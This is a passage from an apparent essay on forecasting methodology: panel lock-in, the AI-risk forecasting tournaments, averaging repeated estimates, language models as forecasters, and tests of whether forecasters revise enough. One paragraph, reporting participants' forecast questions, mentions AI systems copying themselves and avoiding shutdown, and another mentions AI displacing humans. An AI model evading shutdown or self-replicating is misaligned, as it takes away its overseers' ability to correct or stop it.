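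The superforecasters' convergence doesn't show that they learned much, because the spread would fall by exactly 38% if everyone simply moved 38% of the way towards the group's average. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, against 2046 for the AI experts. Todd later found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, which shows that a group can converge on a wrong answer. The experts' figures are even less informative, because only nine AI experts answered the first question at the end and five the second, so one or two people could account for the whole increase. About half of the tournament's experts also dropped out along the way.

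One possible reason for the lack of movement between the groups is that they debated too many questions in too little depth. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI. He thought people spread their efforts at persuasion too thinly over the 59 questions, because the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand causes, and who softened that view after McCluskey pointed him to the relevant research.

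Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation. Perfect reasoners would have moved towards each other, but people who look for evidence that suits them would not, especially when their forecasts can't be checked for decades. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, and people who wrongly believe that others mostly agree with them have less reason to reconsider.

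In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few of the forecasters, and most of them kept their answers. This is not necessarily lock-in, even though AI had improved faster than many of them expected. Most participants had already forecast AGI before 2100. According to the blog post, the main dispute was over whether AGI would cause a catastrophe, and a superforecaster could expect it sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

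### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The institute's next project avoided the problem of too many questions by focusing on one dispute. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people spend eight weeks in April and May 2023 on the chance that AI would, by 2100, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by others in the effective altruism community. The researchers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence about opinion in general.

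Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and nearly all of that change came from the concerned group. The two groups' changes in odds were more similar, with the sceptics' odds rising by 20% and the concerned group's falling by 25%. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end.

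Little of even this movement came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. When two sides move closer, organisers should therefore ask why before crediting the discussion.

If each side had trusted the other's judgement as much as its own, both would have finished between 1.8% and 12.5%, depending on how they averaged, but neither median came close to that range. Minson and colleagues would probably have expected this, since people in their experiments were more likely to favour their own estimate on questions where they and their partner disagreed most. Other advice experiments have found the opposite or a mixed pattern, so the size of the disagreement alone may not explain this result.

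### Lock-in or real disagreement?

Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence against the simplest versions of lock-in. Participants had worked for many hours, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on more than is apparent from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was 30% among sceptics and 40% among concerned participants.

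The two groups differed over what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They disagreed because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, whereas the concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

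Starting points like these can act as anchors. If a sceptic's low estimate came from the slowness of past change, any new argument had to move the sceptic away from that starting point. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that change is slow. But past change is also relevant evidence, and a forecaster might reasonably give it a lot of weight.

The participants' search for decisive events can help distinguish anchoring from justified confidence. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Since they expected even seven more years of evidence to bring them only slightly closer, it is unsurprising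 that two months of talking did not bring them closer.

Individual forecasters had stronger tests. For at least half of each group, the best question was at least about as informative as those in the following two examples, each about an event with a 20% chance of happening. A concerned person at 25% would drop to 6% if the event happened and rise to 30% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% would rise to 3.4% or drop to 0.4%. Anyone who wrote down such figures in 2023 made a commitment that others can check. If the event happens and the sceptic stays at 1%, the organiser has good evidence of lock-in. If the sceptic moves to 3.4% while the other side remains at 25%, they still disagree, but neither is locked in. As with any update rule, though, the figures themselves may already reflect lock-in.

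One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign that surprising evidence had appeared. If so, a forecaster's estimate can depend heavily on a small group of peers, whose estimates may depend on each other in the same way.

### Borrowed estimates

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post, warns that many people who state a date for advanced AI have taken it from someone they trust. Listeners who treat every such date as independent will greatly overestimate how much evidence they have, since most of it may come from about ten people.

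For example, one forecaster might study the question and estimate 2040. Three others adopt that date, and a fifth, working separately, estimates 2060. The five estimates have a median of 2040 and a mean of 2044, but only two are independent, and those average 2050. If the three who adopted 2040 chose carefully whom to trust, their choice is evidence that the first forecaster is good, but it adds much less than three new estimates would.

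The same problem arises when people reach their own estimates from the same few reports. If the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of ρ, then *n* panelists are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 20 panelists and a correlation of 0.2, the panel is about as informative as four independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, it is less informative than two, and recruiting another hundred panelists would hardly help.

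Forecasters in the 2022 tournament openly relied on other forecasts. Hadshar reports that teams' arguments for expecting AI sooner included a well-known report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, recent shifts to earlier dates in other forecasts, and the shorter timelines of people who had thought a lot about the subject. These are sensible things to consider, but anyone who later averages the tournament's dates with Cotra's will count part of her work twice.

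It is unclear how often people borrow others' estimates. In an October 2022 survey, 91 readers of two forums said whom they deferred to on AI timelines, and the most common answer was themselves. But people with their own views were probably more likely to respond, and a famous forecast can influence people without their noticing.

An organiser can reduce double-counting by asking each panelist for two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one that also takes account of what other people think. Scott Alexander did something similar in the Astral Codex Ten post after reading the tournament's results. He had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it to between 20% and 25% out of respect for the forecasters who disagreed. He also suggested that people could keep their original estimate intact, so that others don't count the same opinions twice.

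The organiser should average the estimates panelists reached by their own reasoning, because estimates adjusted after seeing other people's already contain the group's opinion. Asking which published forecasts each person relied on also helps. If 12 of 20 panelists name the same report, the organiser can check whether the median changes when those 12 answers count as one.

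## Asking again

After the discussion, or a few months later, the organiser asks the panel for another answer. Forecasters may see their old number and decide whether to change it, or start afresh with an empty box. The organiser can also ask them to assume their first answer was wrong and work out a different one.

Psychologists have mostly compared these procedures on questions with known answers, without giving people new information between estimates. Their results show how much of the error in a first estimate is chance, and how much of the error a second look can remove. A forecaster who says 2050 on Monday might have said 2044 on Thursday, and averaging the two answers can cancel part of that variation, as averaging across people does.

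Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, worked out when the average of a first and second answer beats the first. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best AI system will score 48% on a benchmark in December, and it scores 60%. Averaging helps if the second answer is between 48% and 96%, because it can overshoot the truth by up to three times the first answer's 12-point error before the average is worse. A second answer can therefore be much less accurate than the first and still be useful, as long as it errs in the other direction. Researchers say that two answers on opposite sides of the truth "bracket" it.

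### Hiding the first answer

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested the simplest procedure in 2008. They asked 428 people eight questions with percentage answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Then, without warning, they asked for a second, different guess, straight away or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 psychology students in Belgium, who could not look back at their earlier answers.

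| Mean squared error | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, straight away | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, straight away | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row the second guess was worse than the first, but the average of the two was better than either. An organiser who asks again when nothing has changed should therefore average the two answers rather than keep only the new one. The gain is modest, though. When people guessed again straight away, averaging cut the squared error by about 8%, so the typical error fell by 4%. The forecaster in the example would do well to say 54% the second time, for an average of 51% and an error of 9 points instead of 12.

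It is less clear whether waiting helps. In the original experiment, the three-week delay raised the gain over the first guess from 8% to 18%. In the replication, the gain was 8% without a delay and 10% with one, which was not a significant difference.

Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed a much larger set of guesses, 1.2 million from visitors to Dutch casinos, who could win a share of €100,000 by estimating the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. Averaging a person's first two guesses cut the squared error by 16–18% if they entered both at once and by about 30% if the guesses were more than five weeks apart. These reductions are relative to the typical error of the two guesses, not the error of the first alone. On the same basis, averaging cut the Belgian students' error by about 10% straight away and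 16% after three weeks. But the casino visitors chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

In the casino data, the benefit also runs out quickly. The average of ten guesses from one person was about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.6 to 2 people. Averaging one person's guesses cancels only their random variation, and in these data the variance in lasting biases between people was about twice the random variance in a person's own guesses. An organiser who has time either to question everyone twice or to recruit more independent forecasters will usually gain more from recruiting.

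### Showing the first answer

Many people repeat their earlier estimate when they can see it. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people for facts about animals, such as how long a red fox lives, and later asked them again, showing only some of them their first answers. Among people who got no advice on how to rethink, about 53% of second answers were the same as the first when they could see the first, and about 24% when they couldn't. A survey form that displays last round's forecast is therefore likely to collect many unchanged answers for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

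Hiding the number also made people's two answers fall on opposite sides of the truth more often. But it didn't change how often the average beat the first answer, which was between 52% and 54% of the time in every version of the task.

In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) studied a common way of prompting people for a second guess. In nine experiments with 8,465 participants, they showed people their first guess and asked for a different one. Some participants first had to say whether the original was too high or too low. The questions included what share of respondents preferred politics to sports and how many points a basketball team would win by.

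| First five studies | Asked for a new guess only | Asked "too high or too low?" first |
|---|---|---|
| Average beat the first guess | 47–55% of the time | 46–50% |
| Second guess moved in the right direction | 52–64% | 49–57% |

The direction question made people worse at choosing a direction in all five studies. Gaertig and Simmons think that without it, people consider the problem again and often give a less extreme second estimate, while people who have to pick a direction are more likely to move further from the middle of the scale. In these studies, the first guess was already too far from the middle about three-quarters of the time. If the benchmark forecaster sees 48%, decides that was too high and says 44%, the average is 46%, which is 14 points too low. When the true answer was extreme, first guesses tended to be too moderate, and the direction question helped.

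Participants had no new evidence, so many of them were guessing the direction. A forecaster who has just learned that the time horizon of AI systems has doubled has a reason to choose one direction, and the experiments on payment for accuracy suggest that people adjust further when they are sure which way to go. The direction question is risky mainly when little has happened since the last round.

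### Assuming the first answer was wrong

Herzog and Hertwig wanted the second answer to draw on different knowledge from the first. Their procedure, which they call dialectical bootstrapping, has four steps:

1. Assume that the first estimate is off the mark.
2. Think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that could have been wrong.
3. Decide what those reasons imply, and whether the estimate was too high or too low.
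4. Make a second estimate from this new perspective.

The organiser then averages the two estimates. For example, the benchmark forecaster might realise that they had assumed no major new model before December when they estimated 48%, and give 70% as their second estimate. The average is 59%, one point from the actual figure.

They tested the procedure on 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. About half followed the four steps, with their first estimates in view. The others simply estimated again without seeing their first answers.

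| Second estimate | Reduction in error from averaging | Pairs that bracketed the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, estimating again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same person, assuming the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| A different person | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Arguing with oneself helped a little over half as much as asking someone else. Of the 50 people who tried it, 36 did better and 12 did worse.

Later work has weakened the case for these particular steps. Two other researchers reanalysed the data with a different measure of accuracy and found no advantage over just asking again. Their measure left out the effect of unchanged answers, which made up about 20% of second estimates among people who were just asked again and 1% among those given the steps. Herzog and Hertwig conceded in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013) that the advantage depends on the measure,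 but argued that the steps are meant to get people to change their answers. Gomilsek and colleagues gave the same four steps to some of their participants, and the average of the two answers was more accurate than the first no more often than it was among people who got no advice.

Error fell more in their experiment when people instead thought of two similar animals they knew well, estimated the figure for each, and used those estimates to revise their original one. A forecaster could do the same with two comparable milestones, for example by looking up how long AI took to go from average to expert performance at two other tasks.

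A stronger way to move people away from their first estimate is to have them answer as somebody else. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, asked some participants to picture a friend with very different views and give that friend's answer. In the first of their three experiments, the truth fell between the participant's first estimate and the friend's answer 36% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary second guesses. Across all questions, the extra gain in accuracy was clear in the second experiment but not in the first, because the friend's answer improved accuracy on hard questions and reduced it on easy ones.

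This is because the range of second answers that improve the average narrows as the first forecast gets closer to the true score. If the true score is 60% and the first forecast was 57%, only second answers between 57% and 69% help. A friend's answer of 75% makes the average 66%, which doubles the error from 3 points to 6. With a first forecast of 48%, the same answer would have cut the error from 12 points to 1.5.

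An organiser can't know in advance how far the first forecasts are from the truth, but can see how much they vary. Van de Calseyde and Efendić got similar results when they used this variation to measure difficulty. If a panel's first dates for a milestone run from 2030 to 2070, the question is probably hard enough for this exercise. If everyone expects a benchmark score between 55% and 60%, the exercise is more likely to do harm, unless the whole panel is wrong in the same direction.

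### Averaging across rounds

All of these averages assume that both answers rest on the same evidence. Suppose a panelist said 2050 in January, read about some surprising results, and gave a fresh estimate of 2038 in June using all the evidence. Averaging the two gives 2044, which puts 50% weight on an estimate made without the new results. This would defeat the purpose of hiding the January figure, because the average moves the forecast back toward it.

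Taking both answers within the June round is better. The panelist could fill in an empty box on the first day, assume a week later that this answer was wrong, and answer again. If the two answers are 2038 and 2034, the June estimate is their average, 2036. The organiser keeps the January figure and shows it to the panelist after the round closes.

The organiser should also average the two estimates, rather than leave forecasters to decide whether to combine them. In *Think Twice and Then* (2014), Herzog and Hertwig found that people were more likely to combine their two estimates, instead of trying to pick the better one, when they had to contradict themselves.

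### What accurate forecasters do as news arrives

These experiments can't show how people should respond to months of news. The best evidence on that comes from Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed forecasts by 515 people on 481 questions about world affairs, from four seasons between 2011 and 2015. People forecast alone and could revise whenever they liked until a question closed. The average participant made only two forecasts per question, and the average revision was 20 percentage points.

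Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people revised their forecasts, by how much, and how often they re-entered their previous number. They measured these habits on a random half of each person's questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half, then repeated this with 50 different splits. Their version of the Brier score is double the one used so far, so a person who always answers 50% gets 0.5.

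| Habit | Lower than usual | Predicted score | Higher than usual | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

People who made frequent, small revisions were the most accurate, and people who made rare, large ones were the least accurate. Those who re-entered the same forecast more often also tended to have greater error, but this link was weaker than the links with the frequency and size of revisions. It was not significant among superforecasters, or after the researchers controlled for intelligence and knowledge. Submitting 2050 twice is therefore weak evidence about a panelist's skill, though it is worth asking what they considered before repeating it.

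Small revisions were mainly a sign of a good first estimate, and frequent revisions were a sign of continuing work that improved it. People who made small revisions were already better at their first forecast, but they had lost most of their lead by the last one. They scored higher on reasoning tests but didn't log in more often or read more news than others. Frequent revisers were no better than anyone else at the start and much better at the end. They logged in more often, clicked on more news stories, and scored higher on open-mindedness and political knowledge.

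### Would larger revisions have helped?

Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if every revision had been larger or smaller. In their example, a forecaster moves from 25% to 45% and then down to 9%. Making each move 30% larger gives a final forecast of about 4%, and making each 30% smaller gives about 14%.

Making every revision 20–30% larger cut the average error of final forecasts by only 0.3%, while making revisions smaller raised it by up to 4%. Yet 65% of forecasters would have been more accurate with larger revisions, against 25% with smaller ones. The average gain was small partly because most forecasters were already close to their best. The median forecaster would have done best with revisions 10% larger, and someone who should have finished at 64% but finished at 60% loses almost no accuracy. Larger revisions would also have reduced the accuracy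 of forecasters who should have moved less, offsetting some of the gains.

The simulation also shows why "make small updates" is bad advice. Forecasters who naturally made small updates could do so because their first forecasts were good. Those with poor first forecasts needed large revisions, and smaller ones would have caused lock-in by leaving their forecasts closer to a bad starting point.

The pattern is more useful for choosing forecasters than for rescaling their revisions. Final forecasts from people who made small revisions had an average error of 0.22, against 0.29 for people who made large ones. That difference of about a quarter is some 80 times the gain from rescaling everyone's revisions. An organiser could therefore look at how people revise on short-range questions when deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust, since nobody can score those yet. The frequency and size of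 a person's revisions were at least as stable across question sets as their accuracy.

But this works only while forecasters don't know that the organiser is looking for small revisions, since anyone who knows can easily make them. A person anchored on 2050 also makes small revisions, so the sizes alone don't distinguish that person from a skilled forecaster. In the tournament, the scores distinguished the two once the questions closed.

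### From 81 days to several decades

Half of the tournament's questions lasted 81 days or less. Over such a short time, a forecaster can start from what usually happens and be nearly right. Among questions that had a status quo, 77% ended with it unchanged. The researchers also looked separately at the questions where something changed or where timing didn't matter. There, the link between small revisions and accuracy was weaker and no longer significant, although far fewer forecasters had answered enough of these questions.

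A first estimate for an AI milestone in the 2040s is much less likely to be good than one made in the tournament, because the usual course of events is a poor guide to a technology that has improved for years. Todd's comparison suggests that most people's first estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. Forecasters in that position should make larger revisions than the people in the tournament did. The researchers warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, where data arrive rarely but matter a lot. AI may fall between the tournament questions and drug trials, with a steady flow of small news and an occasional result that should change everyone's forecast.

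The finding on frequency probably carries over better, since it reflects people taking in new information, but it applies only when there is new information to take in. The 175 superforecasters in the study made about five forecasts per question, and among them the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and not statistically significant. Weekly revisions to a forecast for 2045 are likely to add more noise than knowledge.

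### One hour of training

The tournament's organisers randomly assigned about half of the participants to a training course of roughly an hour. It covered finding base rates, combining conflicting sources, and updating a forecast when new information arrives. Trained forecasters were 8–10% more accurate in each season.

Trained forecasters also made revisions that were 12% smaller on average, at 19 points compared with 22. They made about 15% more forecasts per question, though that difference could be chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the benefit of training. This estimate is less certain than the benefit itself, because they randomly assigned the training but not the size of the revisions. The course didn't tell people to make small revisions, but starting from a base rate probably gave them a better first estimate, which then needed less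 correction.

An AI panel could take the same course, but the part on base rates will help less with a milestone that has never happened. Practice combining two rough methods is more likely to be useful.

### When to hold the next round

Tournament forecasters chose when to revise their forecasts, but a panel needs a schedule. It can hold rounds on set dates or after an event such as a major model release.

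Calendar rounds lead forecasters to update on the passage of time, even when there is no news. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a milestone will happen by the end of 2036, and thinks it has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. If two years pass without the milestone or other relevant news, the chance should fall to 43%. In the tournament, 73% of questions were about events that did not happen by the deadline, so forecasters generally gained from lowering their estimates as the deadline approached.

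The drawback of meeting rarely is that forecasts go out of date. If a panel met only once a year, in April, METR's May measurement would have left the panel's forecasts outdated for eleven months.

Rounds held after major releases are more timely but produce a biased record. In the earlier example of a companion question, a forecast of 30% should rise to 43% if the time horizon doubles within six months and fall to 18% if it doesn't. These average out to 30% over many cases. An organiser who calls a round only when the time horizon doubles will collect only the 43% forecasts, so the published figures will be too high even if every forecaster reasons perfectly.

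Release day is also a bad time to ask, because the evidence then is mostly the developer's own account and a few demonstrations, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence. A few weeks later, the panel can use independent measurements, which are stronger evidence.

A panel can combine scheduled rounds with rounds triggered by new results. It might meet every three months and hold an extra round when a measured result crosses a threshold the organiser announced in advance, as with the update rules forecasters write for themselves. The extra rounds keep the forecasts current, and the organiser can use only the scheduled rounds to report how opinion has moved. The organiser should also record the date of every answer.

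### Language models as forecasters

Some organisers now also ask language models for forecasts. A person can't forget an earlier answer of 2050 on request, but an organiser can ask a model again in a new session that contains no trace of its earlier answer. This would seem to solve the problem of anchoring on a first estimate.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested how models revise their forecasts. They took 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and used comments on them as signs that news had arrived. They searched for articles from the week before each comment, which gave them 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. Each model gave one probability from the question alone, with an instruction that set the date, and another in a separate run with the later date and the news item. The researchers then compared the change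 in the model's answer with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the community's (up, down or unchanged) only 21–35% of the time, while picking a direction at random would match about a third of the time. On average, their forecasts were further from the community's after reading the news than before. Yuan and colleagues describe the models as both too conservative and inconsistent, and inconsistency fits the low agreement at least as well as conservatism does. Giving the models every news item so far instead of only the latest didn't help, nor did showing them what the community thought.

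The models did better when they only had to say whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. One model's agreement rose from 34% to 49%. Part of the difficulty was therefore in turning a correct reading of the news into a number.

Because the two forecasts came from separate runs, the first could not have anchored the second. A fresh session therefore doesn't guarantee a large enough revision. Yuan and colleagues suspect that what a model learned in training acts as an anchor in every session, though they did not test this. If they are right, forecasts of AI itself may be affected more than most, since a model's training text includes many years of predictions that later progress overtook.

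There are two reasons for caution about these results. The models were far smaller than those organisers would use as forecasters today, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The community's forecast is also only a stand-in for the right answer. If Metaculus users react too little to news, a model that matched them would too.

Warning a model about anchoring seems to help as little as warning a person. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four 2024 models, using 100 questions. The warning against anchoring changed the average Brier score by 0.001, from a baseline of about 0.21, and produced forecasts closer to 50% than any other prompt did. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising a probability on new evidence, made the score worse by 0.03. Asking the models to criticise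 their own answers or list pros and cons made no significant difference. The experiment used single forecasts, so it doesn't show whether such prompts would help a model revise.

An organiser can directly measure how much an earlier forecast influences a model's new one, which is hard to do with people. Suppose a model forecast 30% in March. In June, the organiser gives several fresh sessions the same evidence, but tells half of them that the earlier forecast was 30% and the other half that it was 60%. If the first group averages 40% and the second 52%, the 30-point difference in the old forecast has produced a 12-point difference in the new one, so the old forecast has a weight of 40%. Sessions that aren't told any earlier forecast give an answer without that influence.

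The test needs repeating whenever the developer changes the model. A new version has different training data and is in effect a different forecaster, so a shift in its forecast between March and June may be due entirely to the model change. Running the old version on June's evidence, while that version is still available, separates the effect of the new evidence from the effect of the new model.

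## Measuring whether forecasters have moved far enough

An organiser can measure how much an old forecast influences a language model by changing the old forecast and asking again. People usually remember what they said, so the organiser has to work from the record of their forecasts instead. Some tests of that record don't require knowing what the evidence supported on each date, which nobody can look up. They rely on the principle that a forecast should already include whatever the forecaster expects to learn. If you say 30% today but expect your forecast next month to be 40% on average, you should say 40% now. So if an outsider could have predicted, over many questions, which way a person's forecasts would move next, that person was leaving something out of them.

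### When one revision predicts the next

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied this idea to successive revisions of the same forecast:

this revision = constant + λ × previous revision + chance

If λ is zero, the previous revision does not help predict this one. If λ is positive, upward revisions tend to follow upward ones, so the forecaster should have gone further the first time. If λ is negative, the forecaster tends to take back part of each revision, which suggests overreaction. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation.

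In the simple model of revision, λ equals 1 − *a*. The forecaster who started at 2050, with evidence pointing to 2035 and an *a* of 0.4, made revisions of 6, 3.6 and 2.2 years, each 0.6 times the one before. The relation still holds if the evidence changes between rounds, as long as the changes are unpredictable. An organiser can run the test without knowing outcomes, even on forecasts for the 2040s.

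Measuring whether forecasters have moved far enough requires their individual forecasts. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, analysed 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, measuring revisions over three months. For forecasts close to the end of the target year, λ, a measure of stickiness, was 0.40 for the average forecast but only 0.20 for individual forecasters. Averaging can create stickiness that no member of the group has. Suppose ten panelists say 2050, and a new report supports 2040. Five read it before the June round and move to 2040, and the other five do so before the September round. The average goes from 2050 to 2045 to 2040, like the forecast of someone who adjusts too little, although everyone moved the full distance as soon as they read the report.

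Random variation in people's answers has the opposite effect. If a panelist happens to give too late a date in June, the change from March will be too late and the change to September too early, which pushes λ down. Suppose that a panelist's revisions would have a typical size of 3 years and a λ of 0.4 if every answer matched their considered view. If each answer is also off by a random 2 years or so, the measured λ is:

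(0.4 × 3² − 2²) / (3² + 2 × 2²) ≈ −0.02

The panelist adjusts too little, but the test doesn't detect it. Averaging two answers from the same round halves the variance of the random part and raises λ to about 0.12, which is still far too low. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gives a correction for measurement noise in tests of this kind on AI models.

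A panel with three rounds gives only one pair of revisions per person per question. An organiser needs about 50 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a λ of 0.4, and about 200 for a λ of 0.2. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) proposed pooling different questions to get enough pairs. Twenty panelists answering ten questions would supply 200 pairs, but because the panelists all see much the same news, these pairs give far less information than 200 independent ones.

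Once a question has an answer, the organiser can also check whether revisions predict the remaining error. Chang and Levinson (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost High-Frequency Forecasts*, did this with roughly weekly forecasts by Federal Reserve staff from 2001 to 2011, using a method they had fixed in advance. The staff revised their forecasts of current-quarter growth too little, except in the two weeks before a policy meeting, when the forecasts mattered most. They revised their forecasts for two quarters ahead too much. Chang and Levinson think the under-revision fits anchoring on the previous forecast. Pooling the two horizons might have hidden both errors, so it is safer to test short-range and long-range questions separately.

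### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a second test, which works best on probabilities. It compares two quantities:

movement = sum of (new forecast − old forecast)²

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, movement equals the fall in uncertainty for people who use evidence correctly, whatever kind of evidence they receive, so it makes sense for forecasters to change their minds a lot only if they usually end up more certain.

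The proof takes one line. If a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A good forecaster's next forecast *q* equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Its average is positive when forecasts tend to drift back towards 50% and negative when they tend to drift away from it.

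Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, and a benchmark result should move them to 80% or 20% with equal probability. When the question later resolves, the forecast jumps to 100% or 0%. The table shows what happens if the forecaster moves by different amounts. The last two columns are averages over many such questions.

| Forecast after the result | Movement at the result | Movement when the answer arrives | Total movement |
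|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 65% or 35% (half-way) | 0.0225 | 0.1825 | 0.205 |
| 80% or 20% (correct) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% (too far) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero in every case, so total movement should average 0.25. The forecaster who moves halfway averages 0.205, which is 18% too little. For example, when the result raises the event's chance from 50% to 80%, this forecaster moves only to 65%, a squared change of 0.0225. The last move, once the outcome is known, is 35 points in 80% of cases and 65 points in the rest, so its average square is 0.8 × 0.1225 + 0.2 × 0.4225, or 0.1825. The two add up to 0.205.

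The test can detect the shortfall only once the questions resolve. When the benchmark result comes out, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal, at 0.0225 each, because the formula above always gives zero for a forecast that starts at exactly 50%.

A forecaster who ignored the result and stayed at 50% also passes, because their forecasts match those of a sensible person who never saw it. The test therefore detects partial lock-in but not complete lock-in. An organiser should also check how many people resubmitted the same number after strong evidence.

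One person's forecasts on one question can't show that the person moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe. An observer gives them a 50% chance, then raises it slightly after each day without one. Over a 100-day campaign that ends in victory, total movement is about 0.003 instead of the expected 0.25. The observer has still done nothing wrong, because there was a 50% chance of a gaffe, which would have caused a large drop. Too much movement is easier to show from a single question. From a start of 50%, a good forecaster has less than a 5% chance of a total above 2.69, which would take eight swings between 20% and 80%.

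An organiser with many questions can average across them. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the usual statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. Questions that start at 50% contribute 0.25 each on average, so reaching 3 takes 12 questions. Questions that start at 5% contribute 0.0475 each, so it takes 64. Detecting a modest bias takes more questions. In simulations where people received a long series of signals and treated each as 85% as strong as it was (in log odds), the test detected the bias 13% of the time with 10 questions, 25% with 30 and 63% with 100.

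Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made between 2011 and 2014 in the tournaments described in the previous section. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half. Random reporting errors would inflate movement, but to explain the result they would typically have to be about 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. The excess movement seems to conflict with the simulation in which slightly larger revisions would have helped most forecasters. However, Augenblick and colleagues found that people can underreact to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence, and a single average mixes the two.

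The test also assumes that the first estimate was sound, which is a serious problem for AI forecasts. The forecaster who started at 20% when the evidence supported 60%, and moved to 36%, covered only 40% of the distance, but by this test they moved too far. Their movement is 0.026 and their uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.23 when it should fall by as much as they moved, which gives an excess movement of 0.096. Nordhaus's test handles this case better, because the forecaster's next revision will probably be upwards again. If most of a panel's first estimates erred in the same direction, as Todd's comparison suggests they did for AI, the organiser should rely on Nordhaus's test and treat excess movement as a possible sign of bad first estimates.

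A related test asks whether the starting forecast predicts the change. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) fitted this line to the answers of language models:

change in forecast = constant + *M* × starting forecast

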